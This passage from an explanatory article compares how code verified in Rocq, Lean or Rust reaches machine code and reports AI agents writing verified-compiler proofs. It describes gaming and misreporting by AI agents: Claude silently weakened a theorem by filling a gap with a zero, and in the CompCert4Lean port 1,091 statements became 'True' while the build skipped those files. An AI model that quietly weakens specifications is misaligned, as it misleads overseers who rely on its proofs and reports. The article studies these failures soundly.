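Programs written in Rocq or Lean also have to be turned into code that runs outside the proof assistant. Rocq traditionally does this by extraction, which removes the proofs and translates the rest into OCaml. If a sorting function returns a list together with a proof that the list is in order, the extracted version returns only the list. Neither classic extraction nor the OCaml compiler has been proved correct. CompCert itself depends on both, because it is a Rocq program that runs as extracted OCaml.

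Newer tools reduce this dependence. Rocq now has a verified extraction pipeline, and CertiRocq (formerly CertiCoq) compiles Rocq functions to C or WebAssembly through passes, many of them verified. CompCert can then compile the C code.

Lean's own compiler has no correctness proof. It translates a program into C, which an ordinary compiler turns into machine code, and the result runs on Lean's C++ runtime, where the bug that overwrote memory was found. Lean's kernel checks theorems about the mathematical function, so the compiled `sort` could still behave differently from the `sort` in the proof. Lean has a safe way to replace a slow definition with a faster one, which requires a checked proof that the two are equal. In 2025, researchers built a translator from Lean to the language that Rocq's verified extraction uses, so Lean programs may eventually be able to use that extraction too.

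Projects that verify Rust code work in the opposite direction, using a tool such as Aeneas to translate the Rust program into Lean. An AI system proves things about the translation, while the Rust compiler turns the original into machine code. This lets companies verify fast code that they already use. But users have to trust both translations, and an error in the Lean translation means that the proof is about a different program. Suppose the tool turned Rust's 32-bit integers into Lean's unlimited ones. Lean would then accept a proof that *x* + 1 is always greater than *x*, although the Rust program crashes or wraps around when *x* is 2,147,483,647. Running the Rust program and its Lean translation on the same inputs, as Rust-Prover did, would catch such a basic error, but it can't rule out rarer ones.

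Proofs about "unsafe" Rust code, where the programmer switches off some of the compiler's memory checks, also need extra assumptions. Lean's developers say in their presentation that about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software come from such code. A team at Google is building a tool that verifies it with Aeneas. For operations that the tool can't inspect, the author states a precondition and a postcondition, which Lean takes as axioms.

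The table compares these routes. In every case, users must also trust the formal definitions of the languages involved.

| Route | Proved part | Other parts users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| C, compiled by CompCert | parsed C program to assembly | parser, assembler, linker |
| CakeML | program text to machine code | operating system |
| Rocq, classic extraction | none after Rocq | extraction, OCaml compiler and runtime |
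| Rocq, compiled by CertiRocq | many passes on the way to C or WebAssembly | unproved passes, whatever compiles the output |
| Lean's own compiler | none after Lean | Lean's compiler and runtime, C compiler |
| Rust, translated into Lean | the Lean translation meets its specification | translator, Rust compiler |

Foundational proof-carrying code avoids the question, because its proof is about the machine code itself.

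### A compiler proof written by Claude

AI agents can now write compiler proofs too. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, prove a pass of CertiRocq correct. The pass gives every intermediate result a name. For example, it turns

insert(*x*, sort(*xs*))

into

let *ys* = sort(*xs*) in insert(*x*, *ys*).

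Human experts had spent several months on the proof for a closely related pass. Paraskevopoulou had begun a proof for this pass but given up. The agent first tried to complete that fragment of about 1,200 lines and got stuck. When told to start again and follow the experts' proof, it finished in about 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou sent it 114 prompts, a few containing mathematical ideas, and corrected two commands by hand.

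The proof's four parts total 7,783 lines of Rocq. The paper's abstract and Paraskevopoulou's blog post *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) round this to 7,800. The paper's introduction and conclusion give about 6,000, which is probably left over from an earlier count. The experts' proof is 5,294 lines long, and Paraskevopoulou attributes part of the difference to the model's wordier style.

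The agent once weakened a theorem without reporting it. It couldn't prove a claim about the number of steps, so it removed the limit from the statement and filled the gap with a zero. The weaker statement was true, so Rocq accepted the proof. The change was discovered only during the proof of the top-level theorem.

The missing claim concerned programs that run forever. A common way to prove that compilation preserves endless runs is to show that whenever the source program uses up its fuel, the compiled program uses up at least as much without finishing. This fails here because the pass can make programs shorter. In a counterexample the agent found itself, applying one variable to another takes three steps before the pass and two after it, so with two units of fuel the source program runs out and the compiled program finishes. CakeML solves this by inserting "tick" instructions, which use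 up fuel but do nothing else. Paraskevopoulou's paper leaves the problem open and covers only programs that terminate, but the blog post reports a later extension to endless ones, again with AI help.

The first version of the theorem was already enough for total programs. It states that if the source program returns a value, the compiled program returns a matching one. A total program returns a value on every permitted input, so this condition always holds. Since the compiled program is deterministic, it can't also run forever or return something else. The theorem doesn't cover source programs that never return, so their compiled versions could return garbage. A server needs the extended theorem because it runs its total `step` function in an endless loop, which isn't total.

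The theorem's guarantee also depends on what the program returns. Two lists match only if they have the same length and their elements match, so the guarantee is strong for a program that returns a sorted list. But any two functions count as matching, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a program that returns a function.

### Whole compilers built by agents

In 2026, AI agents also built entire verified compilers, all of them in Lean:

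| Compiler | Translates | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Axon | a small Fortran-like language to ARM assembly | 34 days, 38,188 lines |
| Solidus, back end only | Yul, a language for blockchain programs, to Ethereum bytecode | over 1,700 hours of agent time, about $150,000 |
| CompCert4Lean | C to x86-64 assembly | about six weeks, 391,963 lines |

*Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes a smaller project, in which ten agents built a small language with five proved optimisations in a weekend. The code ran to about 7,400 lines, and no person touched it.

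Axon shows how much still depends on the unproved parts. Rinard had a script generate 8,200 short, random assembly programs and compare what Axon's model of the processor predicted with what the real processor did. In 82% of cases, the two disagreed or something else failed. One mistake in the model reversed the order of negative decimal numbers, so Axon's correctness theorem was about a processor on which −2 is greater than −1. The other mistakes were mostly in the code that prints the assembly text. An agent fixed all the mistakes with five repairs for about $19, and the next 4,600 programs revealed no defects. Ordinary programs are in much less danger than the 82% suggests, because the tests combined instructions at random and favoured extreme numbers.

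Ordinary tests had already caught Axon storing values in a register that macOS reserves. A proof could easily have missed this, because the processor model describes the hardware and not the operating system's conventions. The model also still rounds twice when a single instruction multiplies and adds, while the processor rounds once, so the last digit can differ.

The theorem for Solidus leaves out gas, the fee that Ethereum charges for each instruction. A program that runs out of gas stops, so its gas use can determine whether it finishes. According to Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, Solidus produces almost three times as much bytecode as the standard compiler. No person read or wrote any of Solidus's code, but people had to decide which changes to the theorem were acceptable. They also had to step in when the agents had spent days on an unworkable proof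 that the source and the compiled program agree in every state that a particular outside world could be in. People suggested proving the stronger claim that the two agree however the outside world works, as long as it gives the same answer to the same call. This turned out to be easier to prove.

For CompCert4Lean, one expert directed many agents in parallel and sent them 1,071 messages, only three of which gave technical direction. The agents translated CompCert's definitions and theorems from Rocq before writing most of the proofs. Between these two stages, other agents compared the translation with the original and found that 1,091 statements had become "True", which takes one step to prove. The project had seemed to build without errors because the build didn't include the translated files.

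After the repairs, Wang and colleagues ran the finished compiler and the original on 18,807 programs and found identical intermediate code after each of the nine stages they compared. These tests check the compiler's behavior, but they can't show that its theorem still means the same as the one in Rocq. For that, users have to rely on the reviews of the definitions and statements. Those reviews and the resulting repairs used about 59% of the language-model tokens recorded for the whole port.
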